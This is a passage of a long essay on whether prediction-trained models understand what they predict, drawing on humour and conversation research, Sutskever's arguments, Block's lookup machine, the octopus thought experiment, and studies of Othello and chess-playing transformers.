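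In *Inside Jokes* (2011), Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams argue that we enjoy this because amusement is the brain's reward for catching a false assumption. People constantly make assumptions to keep up with events, and a false one that goes unnoticed can do harm. For the discovery to be funny, the assumption must be active at the time and have slipped in unnoticed, and we must be committed to it, not just entertaining it. The discovery also mustn't be too upsetting. Everyone who hears the joke believes the fish are in an aquarium without deciding to. A lottery draw is unpredictable but isn't funny, because nobody was committed to a number.

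Slapstick is a difficulty for this theory, since we often see the banana skin before the victim does. Hurley, Dennett and Adams reply that we keep track of other people's beliefs as well as our own, and the mistaken belief is the victim's. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because with some ingenuity you can find a mistaken belief in almost any funny scene.

There is better evidence that jokes take more than surprise. Coulson and Williams describe an experiment in which Coulson and Kutas recorded people's brain responses to sentences with unexpected endings, some of which were jokes and some of which made ordinary sense. The jokes seemed harder to integrate, apparently because they forced readers to rethink the situation. If that is right, a punchline's improbability doesn't measure all the work a joke requires of the reader.

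Evidence from brain damage partly supports this. Prathiba Shammi and Donald Stuss (1999) tested 31 people, of whom 21 had brain injuries, according to Salon's *Researchers find humor's "G-spot"* (1999). Those with damage to the right frontal lobe did worst, laughing at slapstick but often choosing the wrong punchline for a written joke. Discover's *The Biology of . . . Humor* quotes the researchers as saying that there was "no problem in simple logic" when the story wasn't a joke. This is a single dissociation, so the jokes may just have been harder. The importance of the right side is also uncertain. In *Comprehension and appreciation of humorous material following brain damage* (1975), Howard Gardner and colleagues found that patients with damage on either side had trouble picking the funniest of four cartoons, with no significant difference between the sides overall. The patient in *Positive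 Emotions from Brain Injury* had lost much of his right frontal lobe but could still recognise jokes and find them funny, though he also laughed at many things that weren't meant to be funny.

His case also suggests that being amused is separable from getting the joke. Other patients with frontal damage joke compulsively but are unmoved by other people's jokes, so making jokes may be separable from enjoying them.

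Clark, Nicholas and colleagues (2015), in *Humour processing in frontotemporal lobar degeneration*, asked people whether each of 60 wordless cartoons was meant as a joke, and deliberately didn't ask whether they found it funny. Some of the jokes used stock situations, such as a fall on a banana peel, and others used new ones, such as a snail declaring his love for a tape dispenser. Some of the cartoons that weren't jokes were just as bizarre but made no sense. The 22 patients whose dementia mainly affects social behaviour and the 11 whose dementia erodes knowledge of concepts were both less accurate than 21 healthy people. The first group did somewhat better with stock situations than with new ones, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The second group showed no such difference, but with only 11 patients the study could easily have missed one. The results fit the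 idea that recognising a familiar kind of joke and working out a new one are partly different abilities, but they don't establish it.

Many jokes depend on what somebody in them believes or wants. Samson and Hegenloh (2010), in *Stimulus Characteristics Affect Humor Processing in Individuals with Asperger Syndrome*, compared cartoons of this kind with visual puns, in which one thing looks like another. People with Asperger syndrome, now diagnosed as autism, enjoyed the puns as much as other people did. They had more difficulty with the cartoons about beliefs, and their explanations referred less often to what the characters were thinking. Aykan and Nalçacı (2018), in *Assessing Theory of Mind by Humor*, found a similar but modest effect among 103 students without a diagnosis. Students with more autistic traits chose the right meaning less often for cartoons that depended on thoughts and feelings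 (p = 0.034). However, the two groups of cartoons were not fully distinct. Nine experts had sorted them by vote, and a typical cartoon in the group that was not supposed to depend on thoughts and feelings still got three votes for the other group. On the whole, a person who finds it hard to work out what other people think can still be good at some kinds of joke, but probably not all kinds.

### Conversation

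People reply quickly in conversation. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average gap was about 200 milliseconds, and the averages for individual languages ranged from almost zero in Japanese to just under 500 milliseconds in Danish. Yet people take at least 600 milliseconds to name a simple picture. As Levinson and Torreira argued in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (2015), a speaker must usually start planning a reply while the other person is still talking, and so must predict how the sentence will end.

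De Ruiter, Mitterer and Enfield (2006), in *Projecting the end of a speaker's turn*, asked Dutch listeners to press a button when they expected a speaker to finish. Flattening the speaker's intonation did not reduce their accuracy, but making the words unintelligible reduced it greatly, so the prediction relies heavily on the words. Prediction may not fully explain how people reply so quickly, though. A person could prepare an answer early and then wait for a cue that the speaker is stopping, such as a drawn-out last syllable, and many quick answers are just "yes" or "no".

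A fast reply must still respond to what the other person meant. Herbert Clark called the knowledge and assumptions that two people share, and know that they share, their common ground. In *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986), he and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had eight pairs of students arrange abstract figures in the same order without seeing each other's copies. The person giving directions used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about eight by the sixth, because the pair had agreed on descriptions such as "the ice skater". Clark and Michael Schober later played recordings of such conversations to other people, who heard every word but matched fewer figures correctly than the original partners. The partners could object, ask questions and show that they had understood, while the overhearers could only listen. Like the overhearers, a model that learns from transcripts cannot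 take part in the conversations.

Listeners don't always use common ground to interpret what a speaker says. Keysar and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, found that listeners often looked at an object that fitted the speaker's words even when they knew the speaker couldn't see it, and sometimes reached for it. People often seem to start with an easy interpretation and correct it later.

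Paul Grice argued in *Meaning* (1957) that to mean something by one's words is to intend them to have an effect on a listener, and to intend this to happen partly because the listener recognises that intention. If a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner, the driver concludes that the garage is probably open. The passer-by didn't say so, but her remark would be pointless otherwise. If Grice is right, something without intentions doesn't mean anything by its words, however well they fit the conversation. His account doesn't settle whether a system without intentions could predict the passer-by's reply, or learn to do so.

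Autistic people often find it hard to tell what non-autistic people mean by a hint or an ironic remark, and researchers have usually treated this as a general difficulty with understanding other minds. In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton and colleagues, 2020), 72 adults passed a story along chains of eight people. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains lost more. So some of the difficulty may arise because autistic and non-autistic people predict and interpret each other less well, rather than because autistic people lack a capacity.

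### Which abilities come apart, and how much is prediction?

Language is the most clearly separable of these abilities. In *Language and Thought Are Not the Same Thing* (2016), Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley review studies of people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language. Some of them can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, appreciate music and work out what another person believes. Other people speak fluently but have great difficulty working out what others believe. So in adults, producing good sentences and understanding a conversation partner seem to draw on partly different abilities, and fluency is a poor guide to what else a person can do.

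None of the patients kept a skill after entirely losing perception, understanding or agency. Shebalin could still hear, and he could decide how he wanted a symphony to go. A blindfold chess player doesn't see a board, but she tracks the pieces from the moves her opponent announces, so she still perceives the state of the game in the sense that matters here. The human evidence supports splitting each capacity into smaller parts, some of which a person can do without, but it includes no example of a skilled person who has only prediction.

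All four skills involve prediction, but not always of the same kind. Someone listening to a melody or waiting for a friend to finish a sentence predicts what will come next, which is close to what prediction-trained models learn to do. A chess player predicts what would follow from a move she hasn't made. Musicians do this too. Martin, Ellefsen and Torresen (2018) point out in *Deep Predictive Models in Interactive Music* that performers predict the sound a gesture will produce and what the rest of the group will do. A comic deciding whether to cut a story short also has to predict what would follow from doing so.

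A person may predict well what comes next and still lack the skill. In *Tracking of pitch probabilities in congenital amusia*, Omigie, Pearce and Stewart (2012) used IDyOM to choose probable and improbable notes in melodies. They asked people to identify a note's tone colour as fast as they could, which required no judgement about the tune. People with amusia, like everyone else, were faster when the note was probable, so they had learned something of how melodies usually go. But they did significantly worse than other people when they had to say how expected each note was.

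## Does good enough prediction require understanding?

People with amusia seem to predict melodies only roughly, so their case doesn't show whether a much better predictor would have to understand what it was predicting. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, argued in 2023 that it would. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means that you understand "the underlying reality that led to ...". He accepted that a model learns statistics, but thought it couldn't fully capture the statistics of human writing without capturing how people think, feel and act, which is what produces them.

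His argument comes to roughly this:

1. Text comes from processes in the world, including the thoughts of the people who write it.
2. A model can predict text well enough only by modelling those processes.
3. Modelling those processes is understanding them.
4. Therefore a model that predicts text well enough understands the processes behind it.

The argument also covers chess transcripts and recordings of music, because they come from processes in the world. Sutskever treats understanding as a matter of degree. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a public conversation with NVIDIA head Jensen Huang, he calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network learns the world in finer detail as its predictions improve.

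An early result that encouraged Ilya Sutskever came from a network that he, Alec Radford and Rafal Jozefowicz trained in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, although the network was never given star ratings. That unit alone could sort favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with 92 per cent accuracy, and the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing the unit at an extreme value. A reviewer's opinion affects many of the words still to come, so tracking it improves the predictions. This is a modest sort of understanding, since anyone could classify many reviews by looking for words like "awful".

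### Modelling the writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, proposes that language models predict a document partly by inferring what its writer believes, wants and intends. To demonstrate this, he generated 10,000 articles for a made-up encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small network to predict the articles without telling it who had written what.

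The network then wrote articles of its own. About a third fitted the first kind of author, a third fitted the second, and a third fitted only the authors who believed everything, which matches the mixture in the training data. Andreas also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activity. The probe identified the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the activity partway through an article. Finally, he set the internal activity to its average for the first kind of author, and 89 per cent of the time the network produced what such an author would write.

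Real writers are less tidy, but Andreas finds similar effects in real models. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) edited a model's representation of a beaker to make the beaker empty, and the model stopped generating instructions to pour from it. Lin, Hilton and Evans asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong, and about 38 per cent of the models' answers were truthful. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, the figure rose to 58 per cent, so some of the earlier mistakes were due to whose answers the models were predicting, not to what they had learned. Andreas doesn't claim that such a model has beliefs of its own. Its training data come from people who disagree, and he thinks it represents only small parts of what any of them believes or wants. His evidence is from 2022 or earlier, when models often contradicted themselves within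 a paragraph.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) explains why training a model to predict human writing doesn't limit it to being as clever as the writers. Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their two prime factors, and one line reads 8,633, 89, 97. The person who wrote it probably chose 89 and 97 and did the easy job of multiplying them. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. Likewise, to predict a scientist's report of an experiment, a model has to foresee the result that the scientist only had to report. Predicting someone's mistakes can also be harder than making them, and an actress who can play you accurately, errors included, isn't necessarily as error-prone as you are.

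*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an imaginary physics professor who thinks silently about a student's question and then gives a new answer. It concludes that a model able to predict such an answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. That is plausible if the model can do this reliably, but it doesn't show that any model can. Factorising 300-digit numbers would also lower a model's loss, but we don't expect training to teach it how. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. One reason for the gap, according to Andreas, is that a network does a fixed amount of computation per item, while planning can require an open-ended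 search. Writing out intermediate steps eases this limit but doesn't remove it.

### A predictor that only looks things up

Perhaps good prediction doesn't need any modelling. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined that programmers had written down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing. Each time a judge types something, a machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the one so far and prints its next line. The machine would do well in Turing's test, but it only looks up replies, and the only intelligence involved is the programmers'. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, and that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence.

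A table that listed the right probabilities for the next word after every possible text would likewise be a perfect predictor, since no predictor could have a lower loss. So premise 2 is false if it applies to every conceivable predictor.

But nobody could build the table. If ten words were plausible at each point, there would be $10^{80}$ plausible texts only 80 words long, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a very large model has only about a trillion ($10^{12}$) parameters. A real model that predicts new text well must therefore compute its probabilities from regularities that take up far less space than the texts would. This compression reply is a good reason not to think of language models as huge tables, but it doesn't refute Block, who was asking what intelligence is and needed only a machine that was possible in principle. *Behaviorism and psychologism*,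 a published reply to Block, argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

The compression reply also doesn't prove Sutskever's claim. IDyOM's counts of which notes follow which are compact compared with a list of all possible melodies, but they hardly model what composers think about.

A real network can resemble a table early in training and a rule later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 20 makes 7. The network soon got nearly all its training examples right but failed on sums it hadn't seen. Much later in training, it began to get those right too. The researchers found that it was now treating numbers as angles and adding them by rotating around a circle. But this clock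 has only 12,769 possible sums and one short rule covers them all, whereas no such rule covers human writing.

### The last line of a detective story

Sutskever's own example, in the conversation with Huang, is a detective novel. On the last page the detective gathers everyone together and announces the criminal's name, and the model has to predict it. Suppose that there are eight suspects, that each name is a single item, and that the vocabulary has 50,000 items. With some invented but reasonable probabilities, the losses might look like this:

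| What the predictor uses | Probability it gives to the right name | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the size of the vocabulary | 1/50,000 | 15.6 |
| Grammar and the list of suspects | 1/8 | 3 |
| Those and the habits of the genre | 1/4 | 2 |
| All of these and the clues | 19/20 | 0.07 |

Grammar shows that the next word is a name, and the earlier pages supply the candidates. Genre conventions narrow the list, since the murderer is rarely the person the police arrest early on. These shortcuts remove more than 13 of the 15.6 bits of uncertainty without using the evidence.

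To see why they can't remove the rest, suppose the publisher prints two versions of the novel in equal numbers. The murderer is left-handed. In one version a single sentence mentions that the nurse writes with her left hand, and the nurse is guilty. In the other the sentence is about the nephew, and he is guilty. A predictor that ignores this sentence has to give the same probabilities in both versions. The best it can do is to give the nurse and the nephew half each, which costs one bit. A predictor that uses the sentence properly can get close to zero. In general, if $X$ is the next word, $C$ is a clue and $R$ is the rest of the story, the least that ignoring the clue can cost is

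$$H(X\mid R)-H(X\mid R,C)$$

where $H$ is the lowest average loss anyone could achieve with the information after the bar.

However, a model can also use a clue through a shortcut. It might have learned from other detective stories that the left-handed character did it, and this rule would remove the whole bit of uncertainty. The rule would fail in a novel where the murderer had faked a left-handed blow to frame the nurse. Another rule could cover faked blows, and another the exceptions to that rule. As the stories become more varied, the list of rules keeps growing, while a model of how wounds, hands and motives are related can stay about the same size and handle new combinations. This is the best argument for premise 2, but it works only if the data are varied enough and the network can find the more general solution.

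Some loss will remain however much the predictor understands. If the author tossed a coin to decide between the nurse and the nephew and left no clue, no predictor can average less than one bit of loss on the murderer's name. As Sutskever put it in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), a model "can't see the future" but can narrow down the possibilities. Loss can also be low without understanding. If a model has read reviews that give away the ending of a famous novel, it can name the murderer without following the plot.

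Solving the murder also lowers a model's average loss very little. In a novel of 80,000 words, saving two bits on one name lowers it by 0.000025 bits per word, though the real gain is somewhat larger because clues affect other words too. A model could have an excellent average and never solve a case, because the average depends mostly on spelling, grammar, stock phrases and the topic. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even fairly small models predicted the next token better than people did. Those models understood much less than people do, so a lower average loss doesn't mean more understanding when we compare different kinds of predictor.

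In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues found that models could predict routes through New York well without learning an accurate map of the city. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys, and the models nearly always proposed turns that a driver could make. But the map the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets that don't and couldn't exist. When forced to take a detour, the models often failed to complete the route, whereas someone who understood the city's layout would have found another way.

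Gary Marcus, whom The New Atlantis quotes, wrote in 2023 that language models are "incapable of understanding" because they lack world models. This reverses premise 2. Researchers can check what networks contain, and they have been able to do so most clearly in networks that learn from records of Othello and chess games. Sutskever has since become less confident about existing models. In an interview that Patel (2025) published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was talking about deployed models, which have also had post-training, and a better predictor might generalize better. But generalizing to new cases is a large part of understanding, and very good prediction had not yet made models do it well enough.

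### Writers, the world and the octopus

Even a model that perfectly captured the processes behind text might capture only what people think about the world, and not the world itself. In New Savanna's *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024), Benzon objects that Sutskever conflates the two. Someone who writes about the sea has seen it, but the words don't contain the sea, so Benzon thinks a model can only approximate the writer's picture of it.

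If every writer shared a mistake, a model would indeed learn to predict the mistake. A model trained on chemistry books from the 1780s would learn to predict the claim that heat is a fluid. But those books also contain measured temperatures and weights that didn't depend on what the chemists believed, and the times in a printed tide table depend on the moon even if the printer doesn't know what causes tides. So text does carry information about the world beyond its writers' opinions, but only about what somebody has observed and written down. Benzon's objection also matters less for jokes and conversation, where much of what a predictor needs to model is what people think.

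Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more radical objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages in English through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, but it has never seen anything that the messages are about. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it turned out, the octopus can produce a compliment but can't build the catapult. Finally, a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between words and what speakers intend to convey, which usually concerns something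 outside language. They argue that nothing could learn this link from the words alone.

The story makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that a system that learned only from words would fail when it had to say something useful about a new situation. Bender and Koller tried a version of the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were useless. Today's chatbots give reasonable advice, but they were trained on a great deal of text about bears, while the octopus had only the messages between two people. This suggests that the octopus failed partly because it had too little text.

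The other claim, that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means, doesn't depend on how well it answers. The usual reply is that text can ground words indirectly. Sutskever told Huang that networks trained only on text can learn that red is closer to orange than to blue, because information about how things look slowly makes its way into what people write. He estimated that a person hears only about a billion words in a lifetime and so relies heavily on sight as well, while a network trained on trillions of words can do without it for longer. Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared text-trained models' representations of colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The two corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

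This shows that a model can learn how colours are related without seeing them. It doesn't show that the model knows what red looks like, just as Chalmers's thinker without senses couldn't fully possess a concept such as "loud". How much this matters depends on what has to be understood. If the octopus could work out how a longer arm would change the catapult's range, it would grasp how the parts of a catapult depend on one another. It would then understand catapults to a fair degree, even if "coconut" were only a name for something of a certain weight. It is reasonable to say that understanding also requires a connection to actual coconuts, but a system could reason well about catapults without that connection.

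Giovanni Pezzulo, Andy Clark, Karl Friston and two colleagues argue in *Generating Meaning* (2024) that understanding requires action as well as prediction. They accept that brains are predictors, an idea Astral Codex Ten uses to defend language models on the grounds that a person predicts the next piece of sensory input much as a model predicts the next token. But an animal also predicts how different actions would change what it senses, and it can test those predictions by acting. Someone who only watches a barometer sees the needle fall before storms and might conclude that it causes them. Pushing the needle back up would show whether it does. Pezzulo and colleagues think that genuine understanding can't develop without tests of this kind, and language models learn from text without making any.

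Much of what people write describes actions and their results. Laboratory reports, recipes and complaints about failed repairs all do this, and a reader can learn about causes from them. A passive learner, however, can't choose the test that would settle its own uncertainty. That could leave gaps in its understanding, but it doesn't show that the learner can't understand anything. Agency is a separate capacity, and a system might understand well how something works without ever acting on it.

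### Why language?

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that the record of AI so far suggests models learn less from video than we would expect if prediction taught them about the processes behind their data. A film of a street shows the world much more directly than a description does. But systems trained extensively on language draw reasonable conclusions about objects, people, numbers and causes, and combine them. Systems trained without language had become excellent at recognising faces or playing Go, but none could reason across subjects like this. Game-playing programs needed far more practice than people to get good at each new game.

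Rothschild's explanation is that language is already compressed. The sentence "Your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store as text. Fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million bits, nearly all of which record details like the wall behind the bicycle and the thief's coat. The murderer's name accounted for a tiny part of the loss in the detective novel, and the part that depends on causes and motives would be even smaller in video. A writer has already left out most of the irrelevant detail. The human viewpoint that Benzon sees as a barrier between the model and the world may therefore be what lets the model learn about the world from text.

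The comparison is confounded, though. Text contains not only compact descriptions of events but also people's explicit reasoning, such as proofs, arguments and explanations of why something broke, and a model may learn to reason from those. Companies have also spent enormous sums on language models. To separate these factors, someone could train a model on a large body of text that described events but never explained them.

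Rothschild says that a video model with no language training would refute him if its continuations showed good reasoning about causes, people and numbers, as would a game-playing system without language that picked up new games as fast as people do. His evidence runs to about 2024. Wiedemer and colleagues reported in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) that Google's video generator Veo 3 could solve some mazes and visual puzzles without training for those tasks. But Veo 3 takes written instructions, so it is not the language-free system he describes.

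Rothschild's claim is about reasoning across many subjects, so it allows that a model could learn a single subject well without language. He describes chess notation as compact, like language, but too narrow to support general reasoning. A chess transcript records every move and omits details such as the players' faces and the grain of the board, so a network that learns from transcripts has much less to discard to work out the state of the game. By contrast, a network that learns music from raw sound has to identify the notes first.

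## What do models learn from records of board games?

Board games suit this question because researchers know the state of a game at every moment. They can compare a network's internal activity with the board, or change a position and work out exactly which moves become legal. They can also train a small network on game records alone, with no written advice about strategy.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

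In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of Othello games. It received only the names of squares, such as A4, E6, B3, with no board, colours or rules. One version learned from about 140,000 human games, and another from millions of games of random legal moves. At its best, the network chose a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time. This measures legality rather than skill, since random games contain no strategy to learn.

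To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers retrained it without any game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The retrained network still chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on the full range of games. Even if all its errors fell in the quarter it had never seen, more than 99.9 per cent of its moves there were legal. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a table of memorised sequences couldn't do this.

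The researchers then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the network's internal activity whether the square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for a network with random parameters. That comparison is important because only the colours are hard to recover. A square is occupied if its name is on the list of moves.

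These probes were small neural networks, and simpler linear probes did little better than chance, so the small networks may have computed part of the board state themselves instead of extracting it from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes succeed if they look for the discs of the player about to move ("mine") and those of the opponent ("yours"), instead of black and white discs. This makes sense because the model predicts both players' moves and the same rule applies to each.

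A network might contain information that it never uses, so the best evidence that it uses the information comes from interventions. Without changing the list of moves, the researchers altered the network's activity until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the number of wrong or missing moves from about 2.6 per position to about 0.1. It worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network can't have learned from examples.

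### Later versions of the experiment

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven kinds of model, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, each model chose an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When trained on only two million games, they still made illegal moves between 8 and 17 per cent of the time, whereas a child can learn the rule from a short explanation. Earlier training on language usually made the models worse at Othello.

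When Yuan and Søgaard had the models produce two moves in a row, between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent of the results were wrong. That is much more than double the error rate for a single move, whereas we would expect the rate to roughly double if a model treated its own first move like any other. One possible reason is that the models were trained with teacher forcing, so they had never had to continue from their own moves.

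They also found that one model's internal activity could be mapped closely onto another's, and they take this as strong evidence that all the models had learned the board. The close mapping shows that the models learned something similar, but they could have learned the same shortcuts.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, provide stronger evidence by changing the rules. They trained small transformers on equal numbers of games from ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, only the discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour, so the same moves can lead to a different board. An intervention designed to alter a disc in ordinary Othello worked nearly as well in this variant, so the network seems to use one internal board for both games. Another variant was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The internal boards for these two games matched almost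 perfectly after a rotation (a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random patterns).

Chawla and colleagues also located a small part of the network that distinguishes the two games. Its signal is strong for squares where the games would have different discs and close to zero elsewhere. For openings that are possible in both games, they could steer the network towards either set of rules. Before steering, 48 per cent of the probability on moves legal in only one game went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 68 per cent, and steering towards the other game cut it to 1 per cent.

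A network that had learned separate surface patterns for each game would be unlikely to produce these results. However, the networks learned from 20 million games of each kind, so the results don't suggest that the networks could learn a new rule quickly.

### A board or a bundle of rules?

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, presents evidence that the network applies many small rules, each covering a few nearby squares. For example, a move to A4 is legal if A4 is empty, B4 holds an opponent's piece and C4 holds one of the player's own. The post finds similar local rules in how the network tracks the colours of pieces.

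Small rules like this are compatible with the idea of an internal board. The rule about A4 depends on the state of three squares, so the network has to compute that state first. Small rules are then enough to find the legal moves. If you count every playable square, direction and length of line, 960 such patterns cover all the legal moves in Othello, and a network with millions of parameters has plenty of room for them.

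Such a network would lack the general rule, which a person learns once and can apply to any line on a board of any size. If the models learn the rule separately for each place, that may be why they need so many games. It would also explain why they succeed with the withheld opening, because games with other openings contain the same local patterns. That test shows that the models are not just recalling memorised games, but they could still be using many local rules.

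The network also takes shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game it often arrives at a move before it has finished computing the board, probably because nearly every empty square is legal by then. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained Othello models to output the whole board. Their boards often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. We should expect this, because prediction training penalises a mistake about a disc only if it affects later moves.

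The choice of games also affects what a model learns. In the study that tested models on New York taxi routes, Vafa and colleagues also compared two Othello models. The one trained on random games learned the rules much more accurately than the one trained on tournament games. Good players avoid most legal moves, so records of their games give less information about which moves are legal.

### Does an internal board amount to understanding?

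Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose replacing this question with one that an experiment can answer. They define a network as having a world model if a simple function can read the state of the world from the network's activity, provided that the state isn't equally easy to read from the input or the output, which would make the result trivial. They call the model causal if the network's output depends on it in the expected way. Othello-GPT does well on these criteria, but they concede that it also uses brittle heuristics, so the internal board explains only part of what it does. Their definition covers the current state of a world but not the effects of actions.

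Yetman uses similar conditions and concludes that Othello-GPT has genuine representations of the kind psychologists use to explain human and animal behaviour. He takes no position on whether the model understands anything.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng went further in his newsletter *The Batch* in 2023, treating the result as evidence that language models understand the world to some extent. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, argues that we need to distinguish using a representation from being able to acquire one. Two systems with the same map of six places in a town and the same method for finding routes will give the same answer to every question about those places. But if both receive a full report of which places are connected in a different town, one might draw a new map while the other keeps using the old one, a difference that no test on the first town could have revealed.

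Othello-GPT developed its internal representation of the board as training adjusted its parameters over millions of games, and those parameters stay fixed once training ends. So although the probes and interventions show that the network has this representation and uses it, they don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples.

Understanding, as used here, has to carry over to altered cases, and Othello-GPT's does so within narrow limits. It extends to new sequences and even to boards that could not occur in a legal game, but it covers only which moves are legal, and perhaps only separately for each part of the board. It is also reasonable to argue that the model has a kind of perception, because it recovers the state of a board that it never receives directly.

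### Predicting chess games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended the Othello research to chess, using games played by people. He trained transformers with up to 50 million parameters to predict 16 million games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The largest made legal moves about 99.8 per cent of the time, and linear probes could recover the board position from its internal activity with more than 99 per cent accuracy. When he edited that activity to erase a piece, about nine in ten of the network's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about four in ten without the edit.

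The network also tracked how good the players were. A probe could distinguish games by weak players from games by strong ones about 90 per cent of the time, although the records didn't include ratings. Tracking the players' strength improves the predictions, much as tracking the author did for Andreas's network.

This affected how well the network played. It won about 70 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and about 17 per cent when Karvonen began the games with 20 random moves. The random moves produced unfamiliar positions, but they also looked like the work of terrible players, who usually go on to play badly. When he raised the network's internal estimate of the players' skill, it won about 43 per cent of these games. So the network could have played better than it did. It was predicting what such players would do, because it had been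 trained to predict moves rather than to win.

### Playing better than the players in the records

A network that imitates weak players can beat them. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer only on chess games by players rated up to 1,000, and it could play at about 1,500. It reached this level only at a low temperature, which makes the most probable moves even more probable.

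Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players find the best move, while the others spread themselves evenly over six different mistakes. A perfect predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.1. At temperature $\tau$, the program picks move $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

so lowering the temperature works like a vote in which the errors cancel out. But if the other 60 per cent all fall into the same trap, the vote goes the wrong way.

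| Temperature | Chance of the best move if mistakes are scattered | Chance of the best move if everyone else makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |

Zhang and colleagues found that the effect depends on variety in the data. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not improve on them in the same way, perhaps because stronger players make fewer careless mistakes and more of the mistakes common to their level. Averaging can therefore make a predictor stronger than any of the players it learned from, but it can't help the predictor find a move that almost none of them would play.

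### Strong chess without search

Google DeepMind's searchless chess network avoided this limit by predicting a chess engine's evaluations of moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and used the engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, about 15 billion in all. To choose a move, a program uses the network to estimate the result of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without examining any replies.

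The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is around grandmaster level, but only about 2,300 against other programs. It learned from a chess engine's judgements of where possible moves would lead, rather than from the moves people played. The engine used search to make those judgements, so training in effect compressed the results of a great deal of search into the network. That complicates the common claim that the network proves prediction alone is enough for strong chess.

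The network sometimes failed to win from a winning position. If several moves all gave it a winning chance of more than 99 per cent, it might choose one now and another next time without getting any closer to checkmate. Estimating the value of each move was apparently not always enough to carry out a win. The researchers had to use Stockfish in these cases.

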